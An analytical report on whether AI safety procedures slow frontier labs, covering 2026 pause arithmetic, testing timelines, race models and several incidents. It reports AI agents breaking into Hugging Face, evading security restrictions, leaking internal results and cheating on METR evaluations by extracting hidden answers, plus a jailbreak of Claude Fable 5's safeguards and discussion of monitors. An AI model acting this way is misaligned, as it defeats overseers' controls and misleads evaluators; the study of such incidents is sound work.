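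The break-even condition gives a rough idea of what better controls would have been worth in time alone. Suppose that without them a lab has a 50 per cent chance each year of a 14-day pause, and that with them the chance is 10 per cent. The controls save, on average,

(0.5 − 0.1) × 14 = 5.6 days a year.

They save time overall if they delay the same work by less than that. The result depends heavily on these probabilities, which are illustrative because nobody has enough history to estimate them.

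| Length of pause | Chance falls from 50% to 10% | From 50% to 30% | From 10% to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 4.4 days saved | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 14 days | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 39 days | 15.6 | 7.8 | 3.1 |

The last row uses how long OpenAI may have paused its largest run. If the release date depends on that run, the longer figure applies, and controls could take two weeks a year and still save time. If the release date depends on other work, even 5.6 days is too high.

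OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, for a total of about 25 days if the second pause lasted 11. At that rate, controls that prevented half of the lost time would save about 12.5 days a year.

Even so, some useful controls would fail this test. In one of the earlier examples, monitoring's 20 per cent overhead slowed a year's research by 11 days, which is more than the 5.6 days it would save. But a lab could buy more chips to avoid the slowdown, and monitoring also prevents failures other than pauses.

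The calculation leaves out most of the consequences of the July incident. OpenAI had to investigate and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and 15 states told it to preserve its documents. Hugging Face had to repair damage to its systems, and that work is not reflected in OpenAI's schedule.

The same arithmetic helps with the decision on-call staff faced on June 27. Suppose stopping the evaluation to investigate would have taken three days, and ignoring a real problem would have led to a 14-day pause. If the stop would certainly have prevented that pause, it was worthwhile if the chance of a real problem was above 3/14, or about 21 per cent. Most alarms are probably less likely than that to be real. If only one in 20 is real, stopping for three days each time takes 60 days over 20 alarms and saves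 14. Stopping for six hours each time takes five days over the same 20 alarms, so it saves time even though 19 of them are false.

This is a good argument for OpenAI's new rule of pausing after a severe alert unless staff can quickly rule out a problem. In June, work continued unless someone decided to stop it. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Both changes take little work compared with rebuilding a research environment, but they work only if an investigator is available to start immediately.

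### Missing process or rigorous process

One explanation of the delays is that OpenAI lacked procedures it should have had, and this fits the first pause well. OpenAI didn't use its monitors on risky tests, and warnings didn't reach the people who could act on them. It restarted the evaluations in July before it understood the problem. If it had stopped the agents in June, it would still have needed better security, but it could have done much of that work while other training continued, whereas after the break-in the training had to wait.

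The opposite explanation, that the procedures themselves held up the work, fits Astra better. OpenAI slowed Astra in August because its own framework required it to after what the tests had found, not because an incident forced it to. A lab without such a framework could have carried on. OpenAI also held up its largest run to wait for evidence of good behaviour that it had not previously required. Better monitoring in May would not have removed either requirement.

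Preparation could still have shortened the Astra delay. OpenAI had treated a model as "High" in hacking ability since February, so it had about six months' notice that one might reach the next level. If the secure environments had been ready by August, staff could have moved the work into them sooner. The total engineering effort might have been about the same, but less of it would have delayed the work. The case for preparing earlier is strong, though OpenAI would have had to build defences against abilities it had not yet seen, and might have built the wrong ones.

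The second pause is the best evidence against the view that the pauses happened simply because OpenAI lacked safety process. OpenAI had just spent weeks strengthening its controls, and an agent still found a gap. The controls were incomplete, but a lab can say that after every failure, so it is more useful to compare the two incidents. The harm in September was much smaller than in the first incident and OpenAI responded within days, yet the pause was nearly as long. So far, better process seems to have reduced the harm much more than the lost time.

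Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). However, Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had an interest in drawing a contrast, and its own models had also escaped from tests.

OpenAI's account of the break-in is credible. A company is unlikely to invent a break-in that brought it subpoenas, and Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI admitted its part. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research also investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. But OpenAI is the only source on how much the pauses slowed its work. It chose which week of computing data to show, and it has an interest in appearing careful to regulators and fast to investors.

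The account may also be incomplete. Another research group, Transluce, reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not replied to questions about this when Kahn wrote. In October, METR and Redwood described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal safeguards during a trial review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

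Even a complete and honest account from OpenAI could not show how long its work in 2026 would have taken with different procedures, because there is no otherwise identical case to compare it with. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the dates it had planned for Astra and for the largest run before July 20, and the reasons each date slipped.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that labs should have to pass another checkpoint by producing structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. How long a run would have to wait would depend on how much of the evidence staff could gather during earlier stages of training.

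## How safety work affects the date of a model release

An outsider can't calculate how much safety testing delays a model without knowing when the company would otherwise have released it, and companies rarely publish those dates. They sometimes disclose how long outside testers had with a model before launch, and that time has fallen from months to weeks or days since 2023. But a company may do other launch work during testing, so the drop doesn't prove that testing used to delay releases.

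### From months of testing to days

The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, says outside testing of GPT-4 began in August 2022, when OpenAI started recruiting experts to probe the model. OpenAI released it about seven months later, in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and described the tests as less thorough than before. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester as saying that this was when "we should be more cautious, not less".

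OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. When another reporter asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

Automation can shorten some tests. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that, before releasing GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request. Ten thousand such chips could do that in about three days. It is harder to speed up a person designing a new experiment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop.

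An AI model compiled miclchen's list from company documents and testers' reports, with some human checks, so individual entries may be wrong.

| Model | Launch | Time outside testers had before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruitment began about seven months before; length of access not given |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About two and a half months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days (METR) |
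| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 4 weeks (METR) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | A week or less (UK AI Security Institute) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 working days (UK AI Security Institute); a week (its American counterpart) |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8 days (SecureBio, a biosecurity group) |

Testing time did not decline steadily. METR had only six days with o1-preview, seven months before the Financial Times story, but later had four weeks with GPT-5. The figure for GPT-4 is also hard to compare with the others because recruiting experts takes time.

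The companies have been vaguer about later models in 2026. OpenAI says it spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards. Anthropic says that government bodies, private groups and its own teams attacked Claude Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before its June launch. Neither company says how long the testers had with the final version.

Google discloses the least. Its only entry in miclchen's list is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outside groups tested for "a number of weeks" in early 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the people who did them.

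### How much of the testing delays a launch

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days (four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. That is much longer than most of the recent times in the table. An evaluation that long delays a launch only if it takes longer than the rest of the launch work, such as setting prices, preparing servers and writing documentation.

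A company could avoid the delay by giving testers an earlier version. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that a model may change so much in the last 20 working days that the testers evaluate something quite different from what users get. A reasonable compromise is to do the slow work, such as designing experiments, on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one.

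OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published how long the other launch work took for these releases, so outsiders can't tell how much of the testing delayed them. But OpenAI did not wait for all the outside testing of GPT-4o, which continued until late June 2024, about six weeks after launch. METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before launch, which left OpenAI a little time to react.

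In a few cases, a company has said that safety work delayed a release. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra came out "a certain number of weeks" late. In 2025, OpenAI also postponed a publicly downloadable model a week before it was due. According to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company needed more safety tests and did not know how long they would take. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

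Extra days of testing do not always produce a clearer answer. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested this way, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it discarded those attempts. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged the model to be close to its rivals in ability, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

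METR also thinks that some questions don't suit a test before launch. Investigators need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out whether a model has learned to hide bad behaviour from the company's monitors. METR has begun to examine such risks in exercises that are not tied to a launch, one in February and March 2026 and another from August to October, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. An exercise like this can take two months without delaying any model, but a dangerous model may come out between exercises.

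### GPT-4o's flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that automated tests of the updated model's ability and behaviour generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for it before launch. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' unease.

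The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured users' approval. A flattering model tends to get good ratings, so a much larger trial would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. OpenAI had also begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, so the training had the same bias as the trial and may have pushed the model towards flattery.

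The update also combined several changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they made the model sycophantic. Uber had a similar problem when hundreds of changes that had each passed their tests made its app slow, but Uber could search for the changes responsible. OpenAI had trained all its changes into one model, so it could only restore the old version.

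By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had noticed a problem with the update. That night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The update had been in use for about five days.

OpenAI then changed several rules:

- Somebody must explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block it.
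- OpenAI can block a launch because of expert testers' impressions, even if the trial with users went well.
- Sycophancy tests became part of the launch process.
- Some updates may first go to volunteers who agree to give direct feedback.

The second rule adds almost no testing time, because the experts were already trying out each model. It delays a release only when OpenAI acts on their doubts. The new tests take longer, but they could still save time overall. In the year since GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. If the April update was one of them, OpenAI had to undo one in five. If a failed update wastes ten working days, a check that always caught such failures would save time as long as it took less than two days per update. One failure in five releases is far too small a sample for a reliable rate, but a check that took an hour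 or two would save time even if the true rate were much lower.

### Prompt changes at xAI

A company can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. An edit takes minutes and can reach every user at once, which makes it tempting to treat as a minor change.

Elon Musk's company xAI had trouble with changes to the prompt for its chatbot, Grok, twice in 2025. In February, the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior engineer blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt and bypassed the company's code review. It promised to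 add measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, and publish Grok's prompts.

A colleague could have read either edit in a few minutes, so requiring review would hardly have slowed xAI. The company already had a review rule by May, but an employee could still bypass it. Software that blocks any edit without a second person's approval would have enforced the rule, and DORA recommends the same control for ordinary code. Peer review works only if the reviewer is free to object, so it is weaker protection against an edit that the company's leaders want.

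### Quality faults in Claude

Anthropic has published accounts of two groups of faults that unintentionally made Claude worse. In August and early September 2025, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice these faults, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. It fixed them one at a time between September 2 and September 18, according to FAUN.dev's timeline. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the complaints looked at first like normal variation.

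In spring 2026, three more changes caused complaints, this time about Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the details.

| Change to Claude Code | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days in use | What the tests before release showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waits | March 4 | April 7 | 34 | Slightly lower intelligence, much faster answers |
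| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's inactivity | March 26 | April 10 | 15 | No fault |
| A prompt limiting the length of answers | April 16 | April 20 | 4 | No fault in several weeks of testing |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off that many users disliked. The second contained a bug. Claude was supposed to discard its old reasoning once, when someone returned to an idle session, but it discarded it at every later step, which made it seem forgetful. The bug got past several human and automated reviews, three kinds of automated test and trial use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments hid it, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

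Another round of the same reviews would probably have missed the bug too. Anthropic later had Claude models review the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is now giving its automated reviewer access to more of that code. Like Lucent's experiments with reviewer instructions, this improves an existing check instead of adding another.

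Long periods of testing can still miss problems, as happened with Anthropic's length limit. Anthropic tested the new prompt for several weeks and saw no loss. When it later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3 per cent drop, and Anthropic removed the limit at once. Running the right test for a few hours would have been more useful than those weeks of testing. The choice of tests also matters for dangerous capabilities, so the fall in testing time from months to days at OpenAI does not by itself show how much safety was lost.

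Most of the lost time passed before Anthropic understood these changes, which it could then reverse quickly. As in 2025, its engineers struggled to tell a real decline from the usual variation in complaints. Meanwhile, some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits as compensation.

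Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might make the model less capable will also go out gradually, after a waiting period in which problems can appear. These changes will take longer to reach users, but fixes without that risk don't have to wait. Although the faults that led to these steps concerned quality more than safety, the same approach could catch a prompt change that weakens a safeguard.

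### Finding faults before the public has the model

In 2026, OpenAI found a more serious set of faults in a general-purpose model while a limited number of its own staff were using it under monitoring. OpenAI had built the model to work on a problem for very long periods without help, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed the faults. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a security restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it published results that it had been told to share only inside the company.

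OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model. Staff turned incidents involving the model into new tests and trained it to remember its instructions during long tasks. They also built a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of steps, because steps that each look harmless can add up to a violation. The monitor can stop a session and prompt the user to review it.

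Before restoring limited access, OpenAI recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. By July 20, several weeks after access resumed, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in earlier that month happened during evaluations that had no AI monitors.

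OpenAI has not said how long the pause lasted or whether it moved any release date. The pause did interrupt staff who were using the model, and the first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, so it sometimes stopped legitimate work. Still, OpenAI could switch off a model with a few users far more easily than it could replace GPT-4o for hundreds of millions. It also had complete records of what the model had done, which it could use to make new tests.

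A model can damage a company's systems during internal use, long before any customer sees it. In February 2026 Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before it let staff widely use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had not done this before. The model passed, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. This was partly because Anthropic found it hard to reproduce long tasks on a network within the review.

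A review that might have found an obvious danger was worth a day's delay, but it could not replace the monitoring. OpenAI has since added a similar check. Its Astra models must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Because staff rely on new models for research, a check at this point can slow that research even when the public release date stays the same.

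### When the government controls the date

In all these cases the company decided when to release and when to stop. In June 2026 the US government began to take part in those decisions. An executive order of June 2 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that a licensing system has emerged in practice.

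Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected partners for defensive security work. On June 12, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

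The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and some of its own weaker ones, and says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and outsiders can't compare the two sides' evidence because the government has not published the order. A Commerce Department official later told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

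On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless programming requests, so some users still faced disruption after the model came back.

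Would a longer review before launch have saved time? If early access for the government delays a launch by x days and lowers the chance of a 19-day withdrawal by p, it saves time when

x < 19p.

Lowering the chance of withdrawal from 20 per cent to zero would justify a delay of only 3.8 days. A 30-day review on the critical path would always take more time than it saved by preventing a withdrawal, but one done alongside other work would add no delay. The formula probably undervalues early review, because losing a model that customers already depend on is worse than getting it late. But it also assumes that early review prevents withdrawals. The US government helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the model was still withdrawn.

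The two sides lacked an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak has to be before a company must act. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company warned that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the rule "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and fair. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has begun drafting a scale that considers:

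- how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily others can find it.

A shared scale would let companies predict which findings could stop a release.

At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of trusted partners whose names the government knew, and planned a general release in the following weeks. OpenAI used the preview to keep testing its safeguards, including how often they blocked legitimate work. But it objected to making this arrangement "the long-term default", arguing that it keeps useful tools from most people, including those who defend computer systems.

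### Outside auditors and approval boards

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

At first sight, DORA's surveys suggest that this will mostly slow releases, since external approval was associated with slower delivery and no fewer failures. In June, as with the worst approval boards, the developer didn't know in advance what would count as a failure, and the people who decided were far from the work. There is also no clear process, which DORA linked to better performance. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the federal framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration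 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Model releases are only partly comparable to software changes, because a board that reviews every software change can hold up hundreds a month, while an AI company releases only a few flagship models a year. Anthropic has promised the government early access only to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, so ordinary updates could go out as before. A 30-day review of every update would encourage companies to combine updates into large batches, which make faults hard to trace.

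A more basic difference between a change advisory board and an outside auditor of an AI lab is whom they serve. The board exists to protect the company's own systems, so it has failed if it causes delay without preventing breakdowns. The auditor may be there to protect people who have no contract with the lab and no say in its decisions. An audit could therefore be worth having if it made one disaster less likely, even if it slowed every release and left the lab's change fail rate the same.

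An auditor that serves the public is not necessarily effective, because an outsider's position can be limited. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on secret information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR accepts no payment for this work, whereas a company that hires its own auditor can usually replace that auditor.

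An auditor's access matters as much as its independence. Many outside groups can only send a model requests and read its answers, as a customer would. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that answering the most important questions may require access to the model's internal workings or to company records. An auditor with that access could examine monitoring, security and incident reports throughout the year, leaving less to check just before a launch, when the company might be waiting for the results.

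## What competition gives labs reason to do

A lab with no rivals could choose its safety procedures by weighing the time they take against the time they save and the harm they prevent. Real labs have close rivals, and in most models of AI races this competition leads developers to take too little care. That result usually depends on the assumption that safety work slows a lab down, which is true of only some procedures.

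### A race in which safety always costs speed

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which depends on chance, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

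Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ, so when µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows anyone's capability and each of the n teams is equally likely to win. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now causes a disaster slightly more often, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

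se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en),

or total safety if this comes to more than 1. When µ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Every team would be better off if they all took more care, but none gains by doing so alone.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

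| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals and more hostility between them generally make the race more dangerous. But extra rivals do not add danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

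Information about the teams' relative positions also increases the danger in the 2013 race, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble and a leader that sees a rival close behind has more reason to cut safety. However, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing for a dangerous military technology and finds public information less risky than private information unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. The 2013 race is fully decisive because the highest score always wins. AI labs publish test scores at every launch, so they know roughly how close they are, but a lab a few points behind can still sell plenty of its product.

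There is some experimental evidence that people respond to rivals in this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a Safe choice moved a player one step. An Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but increased their own risk of a setback after winning. Players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference, and players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

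The effects of rivals appeared only in exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support the original hypotheses, so the experiment should be repeated. The experiment also made the unsafe choice faster by design, so its results can't show whether safety slows anyone down.

### When some safety makes a lab faster

The 2013 model has the same built-in tradeoff. A team's score is c − s, so every precaution slows the team, and a team is fastest when it takes none. In a footnote to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) make the weaker assumption that responsible development adds less to speed than other investments would. Under that assumption, it could still add some speed.

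The evidence from software suggests a curve that rises and then falls. A team with no checks loses time to failures, and a team with too many loses time to waiting. To illustrate this, change the score to

c − (s − 0.4)².

A lab is now fastest at a safety level of 0.4. The number is invented, since nobody has measured where the peak is. A lab below 0.4 can become both faster and safer by adding checks, so competition gives it no reason to stay there. Above 0.4, cutting safety by ε raises the score by about 2(s − 0.4)ε, where it used to raise it by ε. Labs that don't know anyone's capability therefore stop cutting when

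2(s − 0.4)se/µ = 1/n.

With µ and e at 1, the two versions of the race lead to these safety levels:

| Labs | Every precaution costs speed | Speed peaks at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

Competition now pushes labs towards a safety level of 0.4 rather than zero, but 0.4 is still too low for everyone else. The speed curve is almost flat near its peak at 0.4, so a lab that goes slightly higher loses hardly any speed and makes a disaster less likely. The best level for society must therefore be above 0.4. It might be 0.8 if people also lose something when useful AI arrives late. Ten competing labs would choose 0.5 and accept a 50 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 20 per cent at 0.8.

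A lab below 0.4 only needs to discover that better procedures would save it time, and evidence like DORA's can help with that. Such evidence can't help persuade labs to go from 0.5 to 0.8, which is much harder because the extra procedures slow them down.

Labs may also be wrong about where the peak is. If all ten believed that every precaution slowed them down, each would choose 0.1. They would all be slower than necessary, and the chance of disaster would be 90 per cent. They might not notice the mistake by watching one another, because it would slow them all equally. The first lab to discover it would gain an advantage, and the others would have a reason to copy its procedures.

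### Cheaper safety and more risk

Labs may use advances in safety research to take more risk, even though those advances should help by making precautions less burdensome. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of this by Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and colleagues. Each developer chooses between safety and performance, and a breakthrough makes AI safer at any given level of performance. Developers can use the breakthrough to lower risk at their current performance or to build something more powerful at the old level of risk.

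This is called risk compensation. People may drive a little faster with seat belts, for example, though usually not enough to cancel the benefit. Competition makes the effect stronger and can cancel the benefit completely. A better monitor might cut the risk of a serious accident from 2 to 1 per cent. If the lab then gives its AI agents more freedom until the risk is back at 2 per cent, it has more useful agents but is no safer. Amazon's engineers did something similar, with much less at stake, when a formal model made them confident enough to make their database faster.

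Modeling Cooperation points out that making safety easier to achieve always reduces risk if developers are already pushing performance as far as they practically can, because they can't easily trade the improvement for more performance. Safety research may therefore help most when developers care least about safety. When they care somewhat, they may trade a small improvement for performance, and only a large one is sure to reduce risk. Total risk can even rise in the model, but the group considers this highly unlikely in practice.

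*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly finds that subsidising safety-conscious developers does not reliably make AI safer unless they are much more safety-conscious than their competitors.

Competing labs are more likely to keep a procedure that saves time, because a lab that drops it falls behind. If better tools moved the peak in the illustration from 0.4 to 0.6, ten labs would choose about 0.67 instead of 0.5. A lab could still spend the saved time on riskier work, but it would have no reason to abandon the procedure.

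### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues describe careless AI development as a collective action problem, in which companies would all prefer that everyone was careful but each expects to gain by being less careful. They ask why drug companies, which also profit from launching early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for their failures. AI companies pay for a smaller share of the harm they cause, and their customers can't easily judge how safe a model is.

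They also question whether being first is worth so much. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. The race may also have no finish line, in which case a company far ahead has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed, although it may end up with a monopoly.

Five conditions make cooperation more likely:

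- Companies trust one another to take care.
- They all gain a lot if everyone does.
- A company loses little if it takes care and the others don't.
- A company gains little by cheating.
- They all lose a lot if everyone cheats.

Time-saving procedures meet the third and fourth conditions automatically, so labs hardly need an agreement about them. Agreements matter most for precautions that take more time, such as a long review of a model with dangerous abilities. The Hugging Face break-in may have strengthened the fifth condition, since, according to Condon, lawmakers were pressing the whole industry by September to slow down.

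The paper's suggested strategies include correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems and opening more of the work to oversight. The belief that every safety procedure slows development would be a good one to correct first.

### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic's experience with its safety framework only partly fits the race models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first version in 2023, the opposite of a race to the bottom. Anthropic says the framework pushed it to develop better safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and that it put them in place on its own and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

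In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause because it expected later safeguards to be much harder to put in place. One security standard is currently beyond any company, according to the research organisation RAND. Anthropic also found that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments were acting slowly. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive also mentioned competition, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The revision shows that Anthropic was unwilling to promise much more demanding safety procedures while its rivals remained free to skip them. Given Anthropic's stated reasons, it is poor evidence that existing procedures had slowed the company.

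An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out what the company will do in different competitive situations. The first two promises concern models that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
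| All competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, delaying as needed |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first promise is close to the 2013 result that a leader takes as much care as its lead allows. The second could raise standards if all the leading labs took care. But Anthropic doesn't specifically commit to delay if a careless rival is close behind. It says it would still strongly consider pausing, and it acknowledges that it often won't know which situation applies. A lab that wants its rivals to keep promises like these therefore has to show them evidence of its own safeguards.

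In November 2026 Anthropic went beyond what these promises clearly required by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A release pause reduces sales, but it need not slow research if training and internal use continue. However, Amodei also disclosed a training delay that month. Under a simple race model, a company that thought its rivals were about to overtake it would take neither step.

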